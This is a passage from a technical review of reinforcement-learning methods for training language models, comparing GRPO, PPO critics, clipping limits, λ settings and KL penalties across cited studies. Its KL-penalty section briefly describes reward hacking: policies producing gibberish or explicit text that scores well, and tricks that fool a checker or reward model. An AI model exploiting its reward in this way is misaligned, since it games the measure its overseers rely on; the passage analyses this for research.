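ReMax, a 2023 method, also compares responses to the same prompt. Its baseline is the reward of the greedy response, which the policy generates by always selecting the most likely next token (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024). This baseline requires one extra response per prompt and leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the greedy response doesn't depend on the sampled responses.

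*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) calls ReMax and RLOO very similar. Their formulas are similar, but the methods behave differently when the reward is pass-or-fail. ReMax uses the greedy response's reward as its baseline, which is then either 1 or 0. On a question that the policy solves half the time, the squared advantage averages 0.5, compared with 0.25 when the baseline is the true success rate. A reward model would usually score the greedy response within the range of the sampled ones, which makes a much better baseline. The type of reward should therefore matter for ReMax, even though it has no critic.

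The *REINFORCE++* (2025) variant with a baseline is equivalent to PPO with λ = 1 and two-step batch normalization instead of a critic. With around 1,024 responses, the batch's mean and standard deviation are almost constant, so the bias is negligible. Using a batch mean alone adds noise. If the policy solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the squared advantage averages 0.25 with the batch mean as the baseline and 0.09 with each question's own success rate.

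### Wrong answers and all-wrong prompts

Two RLVR studies tested GRPO's components and seem to disagree about whether training on wrong answers helps. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on maths problems, sampling four answers of up to 4,096 tokens per problem and giving each a reward of 1 or −1. They compared GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which used those rewards with no baseline, and with RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on its own correct answers. RAFT++ adds the probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. The scores are average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

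| Method | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Plain REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| REINFORCE without all-right and all-wrong prompts | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Xiong and colleagues added one change at a time on the Llama model to find out why GRPO outperforms plain REINFORCE. Dropping prompts whose answers were all wrong raised the training reward most. Dropping prompts whose answers were all right did little, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing once both kinds of prompt were removed. They conclude that GRPO's main strength is that it discards the all-wrong prompts.

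Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that negative feedback is indispensable. They trained instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 school maths problems, sampling eight answers of up to 512 tokens per problem. A correct answer earned 1 point and correct formatting 0.1. When they set all negative advantages to zero, or used RAFT, the smallest model's answers collapsed to minimal length within 20 steps. Its average score on English maths benchmarks was 25.6 with GRPO, 17.0 with positive advantages only and 8.7 with RAFT. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost less, scoring 37.3, 35.7 and 36.0 respectively.

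The conflict mostly disappears when you calculate the weight each method gives to each answer. The table assumes groups of four answers and leaves out the format reward. In the mixed group, one answer is right.

| Method | Each answer, all wrong | Wrong answer, mixed | Right answer, mixed | Each answer, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE, rewards ±1 (Xiong) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, without all-right and all-wrong prompts (Xiong) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
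| GRPO (both) | 0 | −0.58 | 1.73 | 0 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only (Carrino) | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| RAFT (Xiong); REINFORCE, rewards 0 or 1 (Carrino) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

GRPO drops the negative feedback in the first column, which Xiong and colleagues found harmful, and keeps the negative feedback in the second, which Carrino and colleagues found indispensable. Xiong and colleagues also found a drawback to learning only from right answers. RAFT++, which learns this way, improved faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy dropped quickly, and after about 100 iterations its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it.

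Without a baseline, all-wrong prompts add harmful noise to training. If a policy never solves a problem, every answer gets −1, and the expected gradient is zero because a constant reward gives no reason to prefer one answer to another. The update from any particular sample is therefore pure noise, which subtracting the group mean removes. All-right prompts produce the same kind of noise, but their updates reinforce text that the policy already writes. Updates on all-wrong prompts push down the sampled answers and move probability to other text, which the reward does nothing to select. Discarding all-wrong prompts therefore has largely the same effect as using a good baseline.

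One of Xiong and colleagues' results fits neither this account nor their own. They tried plain REINFORCE with the group mean subtracted, which gives all-wrong prompts zero weight, and found no improvement in reward. With four answers and rewards of ±1, the standard deviation of a mixed group is either 0.87 or 1, so this variant's advantages are within about 15% of GRPO's. Methods this similar shouldn't give very different results, so either some other detail of the runs differed or the training curves are noisier than they look. In both cases, the ranking of the variants is less certain than the paper suggests.

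Carrino and colleagues also report that REINFORCE on raw rewards became unstable and conclude that estimating an advantage is essential. But their raw rewards are never negative. As the last row shows, that run was close to training on correct answers only, so it adds little independent evidence about the baseline.

The difference in how badly positive-only training failed may come from filtering too. Xiong and colleagues discard wrong answers before they fine-tune. Carrino and colleagues describe RAFT as keeping the highest-scoring answer to every prompt, so when all the answers are wrong, it keeps a wrong one, perhaps just because it is well formatted. Their format reward has a similar effect on GRPO. If one of eight wrong answers has the right format, its advantage after division by the standard deviation is 2.65, the same as for a single correct answer among eight well-formatted ones.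 A small model that often fails could learn from this to write something short in the right format, and without negative advantages, nothing would discourage this. Model size and learning rate also differed between the studies, so this is only a plausible explanation.

*DAPO* instead filters prompts because all-right and all-wrong groups take up space in the batch, even though its baseline already gives them zero weight. The share of all-right groups also grows as the policy improves. *DAPO* therefore keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. This was the last change it added and brought the largest gain, raising AIME accuracy from 42% to 50%. Lian found no such benefit on Countdown, where DAPO did best without refilling the batch, which added over 25% to the computing time per step. Lian suggests that the filter may remove the correct answers to a prompt and leave the inferior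 ones, but this can't be the reason because DAPO's rule keeps or drops whole groups.

### A higher limit for rare tokens

Clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so rare tokens have much less room to grow in absolute terms. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 stops receiving upward gradient at 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never restrains it. DAPO argues that likely tokens can therefore become near-certain while unlikely ones, which might begin a different line of reasoning, barely move. In its runs, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

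The team raised the upper limit to 0.28, a change it calls clip-higher, to let rare tokens' probabilities rise more and so keep entropy from falling. The new ceiling for the rare token is only 0.0128, but the effect compounds over batches. A token that gained the maximum on every batch would need 10 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.1, compared with 13 under the old limit. The team left the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero.

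Entropy stayed higher with the new limit, and AIME accuracy rose from 36% to 38%, a small part of the 20 points that DAPO's changes gained together. Xiong and colleagues also added the higher limit to RAFT++ on the Llama model, where it steadied entropy and improved the later stages of training. *Scaling Up RL*, from NVIDIA, reports that the higher limit reduced entropy collapse in GRPO, as did an entropy bonus (a reward for less predictable output) that switches on only when needed.

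More entropy doesn't always improve accuracy. When Lian added a constant entropy bonus to PPO, the policy explored more, but its accuracy stayed lower throughout 520 steps. Raising the upper clipping limit, by contrast, only lets tokens that led to good answers gain probability faster, without rewarding randomness itself.

### Reward type or outdated samples?

Clipping seems to matter more in RLVR than it did for Ahmadian and colleagues, but the reward probably isn't the cause. The probability ratio being clipped doesn't include the reward, and it depends directly on the number of updates since sampling.

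Suppose each update raises a token's log-probability by 0.02. By the second update on a batch, which is the last in Ahmadian and colleagues' setup, the ratio is only 1.02. DAPO makes 16 updates per batch, and by the sixteenth the ratio is 1.35. A clipping limit of 0.2 would block the token's gradient in the last six updates, and a limit of 0.28 would block it in the last three. Clipping can occur even though DAPO uses each answer only once, because the policy has already changed by the time training reaches the later parts of the batch.

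The starting model should matter as well. Raising a token's score before the softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) by a small amount $\delta$ raises its log-probability by about $(1-p)\,\delta$, where $p$ is its current probability. For the same $\delta$, the ratio therefore moves about ten times as far for a token at 0.01 as for one at 0.9. A fine-tuned chat model that puts most of its probability on one token will seldom reach the clipping limit, while a policy that spreads its probability more widely will reach it more often. Consistent with this, Lian's entropy bonus increased the share of clipped tokens, although the reward for solving the task was the same.

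RLVR studies also disagree about clipping, and reward type can't explain that disagreement. Carrino and colleagues removed the ratio and clipping from GRPO but kept the group advantage. The simpler method did better in 17 of 27 comparisons across models and benchmarks, with nine losses and a tie. A fair coin would give at least 17 wins in the 26 decided comparisons about 8% of the time, so the result is better evidence that removing clipping does no harm than that it helps. The paper's list of settings omits GRPO's clipping limit and number of updates per batch. If there was only one update per batch, the two methods have the same gradient and the differences are noise.

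Xiong and colleagues found the opposite with RAFT++, which did worse than ordinary RAFT when they removed clipping. They say this contradicts Ahmadian and colleagues, and suggest that clipping may be rare but still necessary because the few ratios it limits are far from 1. However, their test removed clipping but kept the ratio, which multiplies each token's gradient. RAFT++ trains only on correct answers, so without clipping, a token whose probability has already risen gets a still larger push upwards, with no negative examples to counter it. Ordinary RAFT and Carrino and colleagues' method avoid this problem because they don't use the ratio. Ahmadian and colleagues did train PPO successfully with the ratio and without clipping, but they made only two updates per batch, so the ratio had little chance to grow.

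## When a value function helps

GRPO and RLOO use one baseline for a whole response, while a critic makes a new prediction at every token. RLHF teams trained a critic by default. Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that RLHF could do without one, and after *DeepSeek-R1* most open reasoning projects dropped it. But in March 2025 two teams published PPO recipes that worked on long reasoning, and more followed. These recipes change how they initialize the critic, what they train it on, and how much the policy relies on it.

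### Starting from the reward model

In RLHF, the critic and the reward model both take a prompt and a response as input and output one number. A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model can already distinguish good text from bad, and at the end of a response it predicts roughly the score the response will get.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that starting the critic from a reward model can ruin training on long reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on maths problems with a rule-based reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy on AIME fell. The reward did not depend on length, so the researchers looked at the advantages and found that tokens earlier in the answer tended to have higher ones.

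Reward models learn to score only complete responses. They tend to give half a response a low score because it is incomplete. A critic should predict the score the finished response will get, so its prediction shouldn't rise merely because the text gets longer.

Suppose the copied critic's prediction rises by 0.01 with every token and reaches 0 at the end, and the answer is wrong. With λ = 0.95, a token 100 positions before the end gets an advantage of

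$$\frac{0.01\,(1 - 0.95^{100})}{1 - 0.95} - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.199 - 0.006 = 0.193.$$

Training therefore makes this token more likely, although the answer was wrong. A token ten positions before the end gets about −0.52. Many PPO implementations also subtract the batch's mean advantage, which would generally make late tokens' advantages negative and discourage the text that only long answers contain. This could plausibly explain how the skewed advantages lead to shorter answers, though Yuan and colleagues don't say so explicitly.

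Their remedy is to hold the policy fixed at first and train the critic on the final rewards of the policy's responses. After this pretraining, the answers no longer collapsed. AIME accuracy after 100 steps of reinforcement learning varied with the length of critic pretraining. It was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

RLHF reward models are also unreliable on unfinished text, but the error accumulates less over a 50-token summary. Zheng and colleagues also trained the critic for a while before changing the policy. In the maths experiment, the reward came from the rule instead of the reward model, so the copied critic could also be wrong about finished answers. Yuan and colleagues didn't separate this effect of reward type from the effect of length.

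### How λ shrinks a distant reward

The final reward's direct weight in a token's advantage is λ raised to the token's distance from the end.

| Tokens before the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻²²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

PPO uses λ to compute the advantages that update the policy and, in many implementations, the targets that the critic learns to predict. When λ is below 1, those targets depend partly on the critic's own predictions at later tokens. At 0.95 they extend about 20 tokens ahead, so information about the reward could take hundreds of rounds of critic training to reach the start of a 10,000-token answer, while the policy keeps changing.

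Yuan and colleagues set λ separately for the critic and the policy. They trained the critic with λ = 1, so that it learned to predict the actual final reward, and varied only the policy's λ. AIME accuracy was 34.3% with a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. GRPO scored 35.8% and ordinary PPO 5.6%. A policy λ of 0.95 therefore doesn't by itself make training fail. At that setting, early tokens get their training signal from changes in the critic's predictions, which can work if the critic has learned from real outcomes.

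The paper also reports a run without separate λs as evidence that separating them matters. But that run probably used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic, because its scores match those of the run with a policy λ of 1 on three of four measures. If so, it tested the policy's λ, not the critic's.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems the model could already solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly 100% accuracy. With the policy's λ fixed at 0.99, the model learned faster and more stably with a critic trained on final rewards than with one trained on bootstrapped targets.

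The best policy λ for long answers may be just below 1. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 on reasoning puzzles with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The lower value clearly raised the training reward in two seeds. It gives the first token of a full-length answer about 40% of the final reward's weight. They point out that *DeepSeek-R1* compared only 0.95 and 1, so its PPO runs may have missed the best setting.

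### How well critics judged individual steps

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested the accuracy of PPO's critic in *VinePPO*. They had the policy finish a maths solution 256 times from each reasoning step and used the share of correct answers as an estimate of that step's true value. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, only about 65% of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of this estimate, even late in training. For most of the run, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors were also larger at later steps in a solution.

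The usual measure of a critic's quality had suggested nothing wrong. Explained variance is the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

A score of 1 means the critic predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting a constant. PPO's critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that only distinguishes the two kinds of problem leaves 0.0475 of the reward's variance of 0.25 unexplained. Its explained variance is therefore 0.81, though it may have learned nothing about individual steps. Such a critic is no better than a precise group mean, even though PPO trains a second network to get it.

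Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with fresh samples by having the policy finish each partial solution nine times and using the average result as the prediction. With other settings unchanged, this method, VinePPO, was more accurate than PPO. It reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and two thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model, even though its training steps were slower. Good credit assignment for individual steps in a solution was therefore useful, and PPO's critic was not providing it. The test covered only fairly short solutions and critics from before critic pretraining and the other changes became common in reasoning recipes.

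### Two PPO recipes for long reasoning

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided most of these problems in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* by using λ = 1 for everything. The critic then serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise but can't bias the gradient. They started the critic from the pretrained language model with a random output layer, which avoids the reward model's tendency to score complete text higher. At each step, they sampled 64 answers to each of 128 questions, then updated the policy once and the critic 12 times.

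A 32-billion-parameter model trained using PPO with a rule-based reward and no KL penalty beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero version of the same base model on AIME 2024 and two other benchmarks, in a tenth of the training steps. This shows that PPO can work on long reasoning without special modifications. It is weaker evidence that the critic was necessary, because the two projects used different training data and the 64 answers sampled per question would also have given a precise group mean.

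Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept more bootstrapping and tried to make it safe. They pretrained the critic, trained it on final rewards, and let the policy's λ depend on the answer's length $L$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The final reward's weight at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for any long answer. VAPO sets α to 0.05, which makes the weight about two billionths, so the final reward still has almost no direct influence on the early tokens. The change does lengthen the stretch over which an advantage draws on later predictions, from 20 tokens at λ = 0.95 to 500 in a 10,000-token answer.

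VAPO scored 60% on AIME 2024 with the Qwen2.5-32B base model, compared with 50% for DAPO. The ablations removed VAPO's seven changes one at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λs for policy and critic | 33 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without the higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without averaging the loss over tokens | 53 |
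| Without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| With one answer per question instead of 16 | 55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

The three largest losses come from changes to the critic or to λ. Without critic pretraining, PPO scored far below DAPO, which has no critic, so a poorly initialized critic can be much worse than having none. The seven losses add up to 123 points, but the full recipe gained only 55 over ordinary PPO, so the changes depend on each other and their effects can't be added.

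VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO doesn't isolate the effect of the critic either, because VAPO also imitates correct answers, which DAPO doesn't, and DAPO refills its batches with groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. The full VAPO recipe did give consistent results, with peak scores of 60 or 61 in three runs.

### PPO and GRPO across batch sizes

Wei and colleagues compared the two ways of estimating advantages under the same policy objective in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the number of responses per update, the amount of bootstrapping and task difficulty.

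The maths runs trained Qwen2.5-3B for 800 updates on answers of up to 4,096 tokens, with three seeds. In the terminal tasks, a Qwen3.5-4B agent typed commands into a sandboxed computer for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests scored the result. Those runs lasted 200 updates, with one seed each. PPO used VAPO's formula for λ with α at 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. At these values, about 0.005%, 14% and 51% of the final reward reaches the first token, respectively. The table gives average scores on five maths benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

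| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
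| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In maths, the best PPO version led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. At 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO led the heavily bootstrapped PPO version and led or tied with the other two, counting a gap as a lead only if it exceeded two standard errors. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048.

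Their explanation refines the bias-variance argument by looking at the gradient's direction instead of its squared error, because optimizers such as Adam largely cancel its size. If $B$ is the number of responses per update, the expected cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Here $c$, the alignment, is how closely the estimate would point in the right direction with unlimited data, and $\nu$, the noise scale, is the estimate's variance relative to its squared average size. A larger batch shrinks the noise term but can't raise the cosine above $c$. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers both numbers, so it helps most when data are scarce.

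Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 1,000, while GRPO has 1 and 4,000.

| Responses per update | PPO's cosine | GRPO's cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 1,024 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 16,384 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

GRPO's alignment overtakes PPO's at a batch size of about 4,300. With less bootstrapping, PPO's alignment would be closer to 1, so GRPO would overtake it only at a larger batch size or would just catch up.

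The researchers measured these quantities in two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run. In the running task, PPO's alignment was always below GRPO's, and PPO's noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale grew from 144 to 4,032 as episodes lengthened from 5 actions to 200. In the pendulum task, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 for 5-action episodes, 256 for 25-action episodes and 65,536 for 200-action episodes.

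They didn't measure alignment and noise in this way for the language models, so their explanation for those models is based on the pattern of scores. The terminal results are also less certain than their error bars suggest, because the error bars cover variation across repeated tests of one trained model, not across repeated training runs. Every language-model run also used the same policy learning rate, which may not suit batches of 4 and 4,096 equally well.

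The maths results still help explain why so many teams could drop the critic with little loss in performance. DAPO uses 512 responses per update. In Wei and colleagues' maths runs, the best PPO version led by only 0.8 points with 256 responses and had no lead with 1,024. These results also suggest that VAPO's 10-point advantage came partly from its longer answers or its other changes.

### What a critic costs

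PPO also has to train a critic, so it takes more computing than GRPO at the same batch size. Wei and colleagues estimated the computing time each run would need in an efficient system. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update scored 33.8 using about 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 512 responses and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. At 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing.

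These figures exclude critic pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal tasks and served all the PPO runs. Adding all of it to the small PPO run brings that run's total to 141 GPU-hours, still well under half of GRPO's.

Agents spend most of their computing time generating text, about 80% in GRPO's terminal runs, and they also wait for tools. A critic is more useful in these settings because it reduces the number of samples needed. The saving is smaller for short maths answers.

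### Faults that can look like the critic's

Qi and colleagues found that PPO can fail in several ways that have little to do with whether critics are useful. In their test on solvable problems, ordinary PPO collapsed even at λ = 1, and a team that saw only this result might have blamed the critic. Training became stable when they replaced ratio clipping with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability, which gives rare tokens' probabilities more room to change.

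Lowering the policy's λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, because the critic sometimes predicted values below 0 or above 1 although every reward was 0 or 1. A transformation that kept the critic's predictions between 0 and 1 fixed the instability and also sped up learning on a larger set of 40,300 problems.

They then stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation over the batch, a step Liu and colleagues had also found harmful on easy problems. This change reduced overfitting in the small test but helped only modestly on the larger set, where the policy still had plenty to learn.

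Qi and colleagues compared the full recipe, BPCO, which sampled one answer per problem, with a group method that sampled 16 answers per problem on fewer problems. Both methods sampled the same total number of answers. BPCO did better on AIME 2025 with the fine-tuned model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and about equally well with the base version. The comparison doesn't count the compute used by BPCO's critic.

### Giving the critic the answer

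The critic is used only during training, so its inputs can include information the policy never gets, such as the reference answer to a maths problem. Like any baseline, a critic with the reference answer leaves the expected gradient unchanged at λ = 1, because the answer was fixed before the policy chose its token. The critic's inputs cannot include the rest of the response or its grade, because both depend on that token.

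Venkatraman and colleagues tested such critics with 4-billion-parameter models. They gave the critic the solved grid in a Sudoku task where the policy filled in one cell per turn. An ordinary critic did worse than the group mean, and the critic with the solution did better than both. The ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle itself to judge a half-filled grid.

Extra information other than an answer can also help the critic. In a task about predicting what a program does, the critic received the other three responses to the same prompt and their rewards, and it again beat both an ordinary critic and the group mean. The evidence is training rewards over two or three seeds, so it shows faster learning on the training tasks, not better results on new ones.

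Wei and colleagues found much less benefit in maths. All their main PPO runs gave the critic reference answers and solutions. When they removed this information in runs with light bootstrapping, accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems and by 0.3 on the benchmark average. At the last token, the critic with this information explained 97% of the variance in rewards and the one without it explained 53%, but at the start of an answer they explained nearly the same share. The reference answer seems to help most after the policy has written its own, when few choices remain, whereas in Sudoku the solution is useful from the first move.

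Qi and colleagues' results fall between these. When training on their 40,300 problems, giving the critic the reference answer sped up training and raised AIME accuracy. When training on the 1,460 easy ones, it also sped up training, but held-out accuracy peaked earlier and then fell, which suggests that the policy overfitted sooner.

A team can also avoid choosing between a critic and a group mean in advance. Venkatraman and colleagues' method TETHER uses a weighted average of the two:

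$$b = (1-\rho)\, b_{\text{group}} + \rho\, V.$$

TETHER starts with ρ at 0, which makes the baseline the mean reward of the other responses, and during training updates ρ to the value that would have best predicted recent rewards. The ρ for each batch is computed from earlier batches, so the baseline doesn't depend on the rewards it is subtracted from. TETHER reached a higher training reward than the ordinary critic on all four tasks. On Sudoku it still fell short of the group mean, although ρ ended higher there than on any other task. The researchers suspect that a poor critic early in the run had lasting effects. *EVPO* (2026) bases a similar choice on explained variance, and reports that its sign reliably predicts whether the critic helps or hurts. When explained variance is negative, subtracting the critic's prediction increases the variance of the rewards.

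### Where the reward could still matter

Every reward in Wei and colleagues' experiments came from a rule, a simulator or a test script. They show that batch size, bootstrapping and the task can reverse the ranking of PPO and GRPO even when the type of reward stays the same. But they didn't test a learned reward, so they can't rule out that the type of reward also matters.

Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts with a reward closer to a learned one. Another language model scored each response against written criteria for that prompt. BPCO learned faster than the group method, which eventually caught up. Showing the criteria to the critic improved its predictions but not the policy. These results resemble those with rule-based rewards, but a reward model trained on preferences may make different errors from this judge, an off-the-shelf model following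 written criteria.

Two of the newer fixes for value functions also suit checkable tasks better. One uses a known reward range, which rule-based rewards usually have but reward-model scores lack unless they are clipped. The other uses a reference answer, which is available for a maths problem but not for a request for a poem.

Noise is another reason to expect reward type to have some effect. If a reward's errors are random, a critic trained on many responses can average them out, and a policy that bootstraps from the critic relies less on any single noisy score. *VRPO* (2025) redesigns the critic to filter out noise and reports more robust training in RLHF and other tasks. But *DVPO* (2025) describes the risk that noisy rewards destabilize an ordinary critic's training by giving it highly variable targets.

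*VIMPO* (2026) tested the effect of noise by randomly flipping 25% of the rewards in maths training. Its method, which learns values without a separate critic, still outperformed GRPO on every benchmark, with an especially large gap on AIME. Random flips turn a true success rate of $p$ into an observed average of $0.25 + 0.5p$, which halves the differences between answers but keeps their order. A reward model that consistently favours long answers can change the order. A critic would learn to expect the same bonus for length, and averaging would not remove it.

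## Whether to keep a KL penalty

Keeping the reward accurate is only one purpose of the KL penalty, so the type of reward may not fully explain the conflict over whether to keep the penalty. Researchers often attribute the conflict to reward type because a reward model is reliable only near the text it was trained on, while a correct checker is reliable everywhere.

### What the penalty is for

Teams also use the penalty to preserve fluency and other skills that the reward doesn't measure, and to steady training.

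Early experiments by Ziegler and colleagues show why fluency needs protecting. In one test, the reward was the score of a classifier trained to recognize positive Amazon reviews. Without a KL penalty, GPT-2 continued a sentence about a woman's love with strings such as "easily easily easily". The classifier had never learned to score gibberish, and no other part of the reward favored English.

A bug later showed that a KL penalty can keep text fluent without making it good. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, but it also altered the penalty in a way that still favoured natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write exactly that, whatever the prompt.

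### The optimum under a penalty

If training fully maximizes the reward minus the penalty, the policy ends up at

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response starts from its probability under the reference model and gains a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

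With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the formula for $Z$ in Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, gives the success rate directly. If the reference model succeeds with probability $p$, the optimal policy succeeds with probability

$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and a starting success rate of 20%, the factor $e^{2}$ is 7.39, so correct answers have a weight of $0.2 \times 7.39 = 1.48$ against 0.8 for wrong ones. The success rate rises to $1.48 / 2.28$, or about 65%, and the penalty stops it from going higher.

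Because the reward can't exceed 1, no response can gain more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, however wrong the checker's score is. A learned reward usually has no such limit. Suppose the reference model produces a nonsensical response once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 10 points above everything else. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 490 million, and the nonsensical response makes up about 99.8% of the policy's output.

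The cap offers real protection only when $\beta$ is large, however, and teams rarely use such values.

| β | Largest possible factor | Success from 20% | Success from 1% | Success from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.98% | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | About 10⁴³⁴ | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

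With DeepSeek-R1-Zero's KL coefficient of 0.001, the optimal policy under the penalty gets nearly everything right, but in principle it could instead rely almost entirely on a trick that fools the checker. Training can reinforce a trick only after sampling it, which gives some protection against very rare ones.

A pass-or-fail reward has another advantage at any positive $\beta$. It gives a trick and an honest correct answer the same score, so the trick becomes the more common of the two only on questions where honest successes were even rarer than the trick before training. A reward model can score the trick higher than any honest answer, and the trick can then become more common than honest successes on every question.

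These statements describe where training would end if it ran to completion. In the Amazon review test, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best possible reward at each distance from the reference model. After two million sampled continuations, their policies were still well short of that reward, and longer training closed most of the gap.

### How RLHF teams set its strength

For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues chose a distance and let the software find the $\beta$ that produced it. After each batch, the software raised $\beta$ by up to 2% if the policy was too far from the reference model and lowered it by up to 2% if it was too close. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence. At 10 nats, a typical response is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.)

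Ouyang and colleagues had people rate models trained with different KL penalty coefficients $\beta$. Ratings were poor with no penalty and with $\beta = 2$, and best with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02. This is some of the most direct evidence for a penalty in RLHF, because the ratings came from people rather than the reward model. The runs also included ordinary next-token training on pretraining text, and the penalty still helped.

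Zheng and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.05 and found the penalty critical to stable training. They note that Anthropic had used 0.001 and seen no significant effect. These findings hardly conflict, since one weight is 50 times the other. When the team compared several weights, each looser penalty led to higher rewards and more drift. This shows that the penalty controls drift reliably, but it can't identify the best weight, because the team had already found that higher rewards didn't mean better answers. The alternatives they tried were less reliable. Changing the ratio-clipping limit made little difference and did not stabilize training in the same way. An entropy bonus could work, but a 10% change in one of its thresholds made training fail.

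### Does the penalty improve quality or just stop training sooner?

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty and found evidence against it, although their often-cited work on over-optimization shows quality rising and then falling, which looks like a strong argument for a penalty. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths, and compared the policies at equal distances from the starting model.

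At a given KL distance from the initial policy, a KL penalty raised the score from the reward model used in training but did not measurably improve the score from the larger model that stood in for human judgement. The extra reward was apparently all error, which widened the gap between measured and true quality. In effect, the penalty did no more than stop training sooner.

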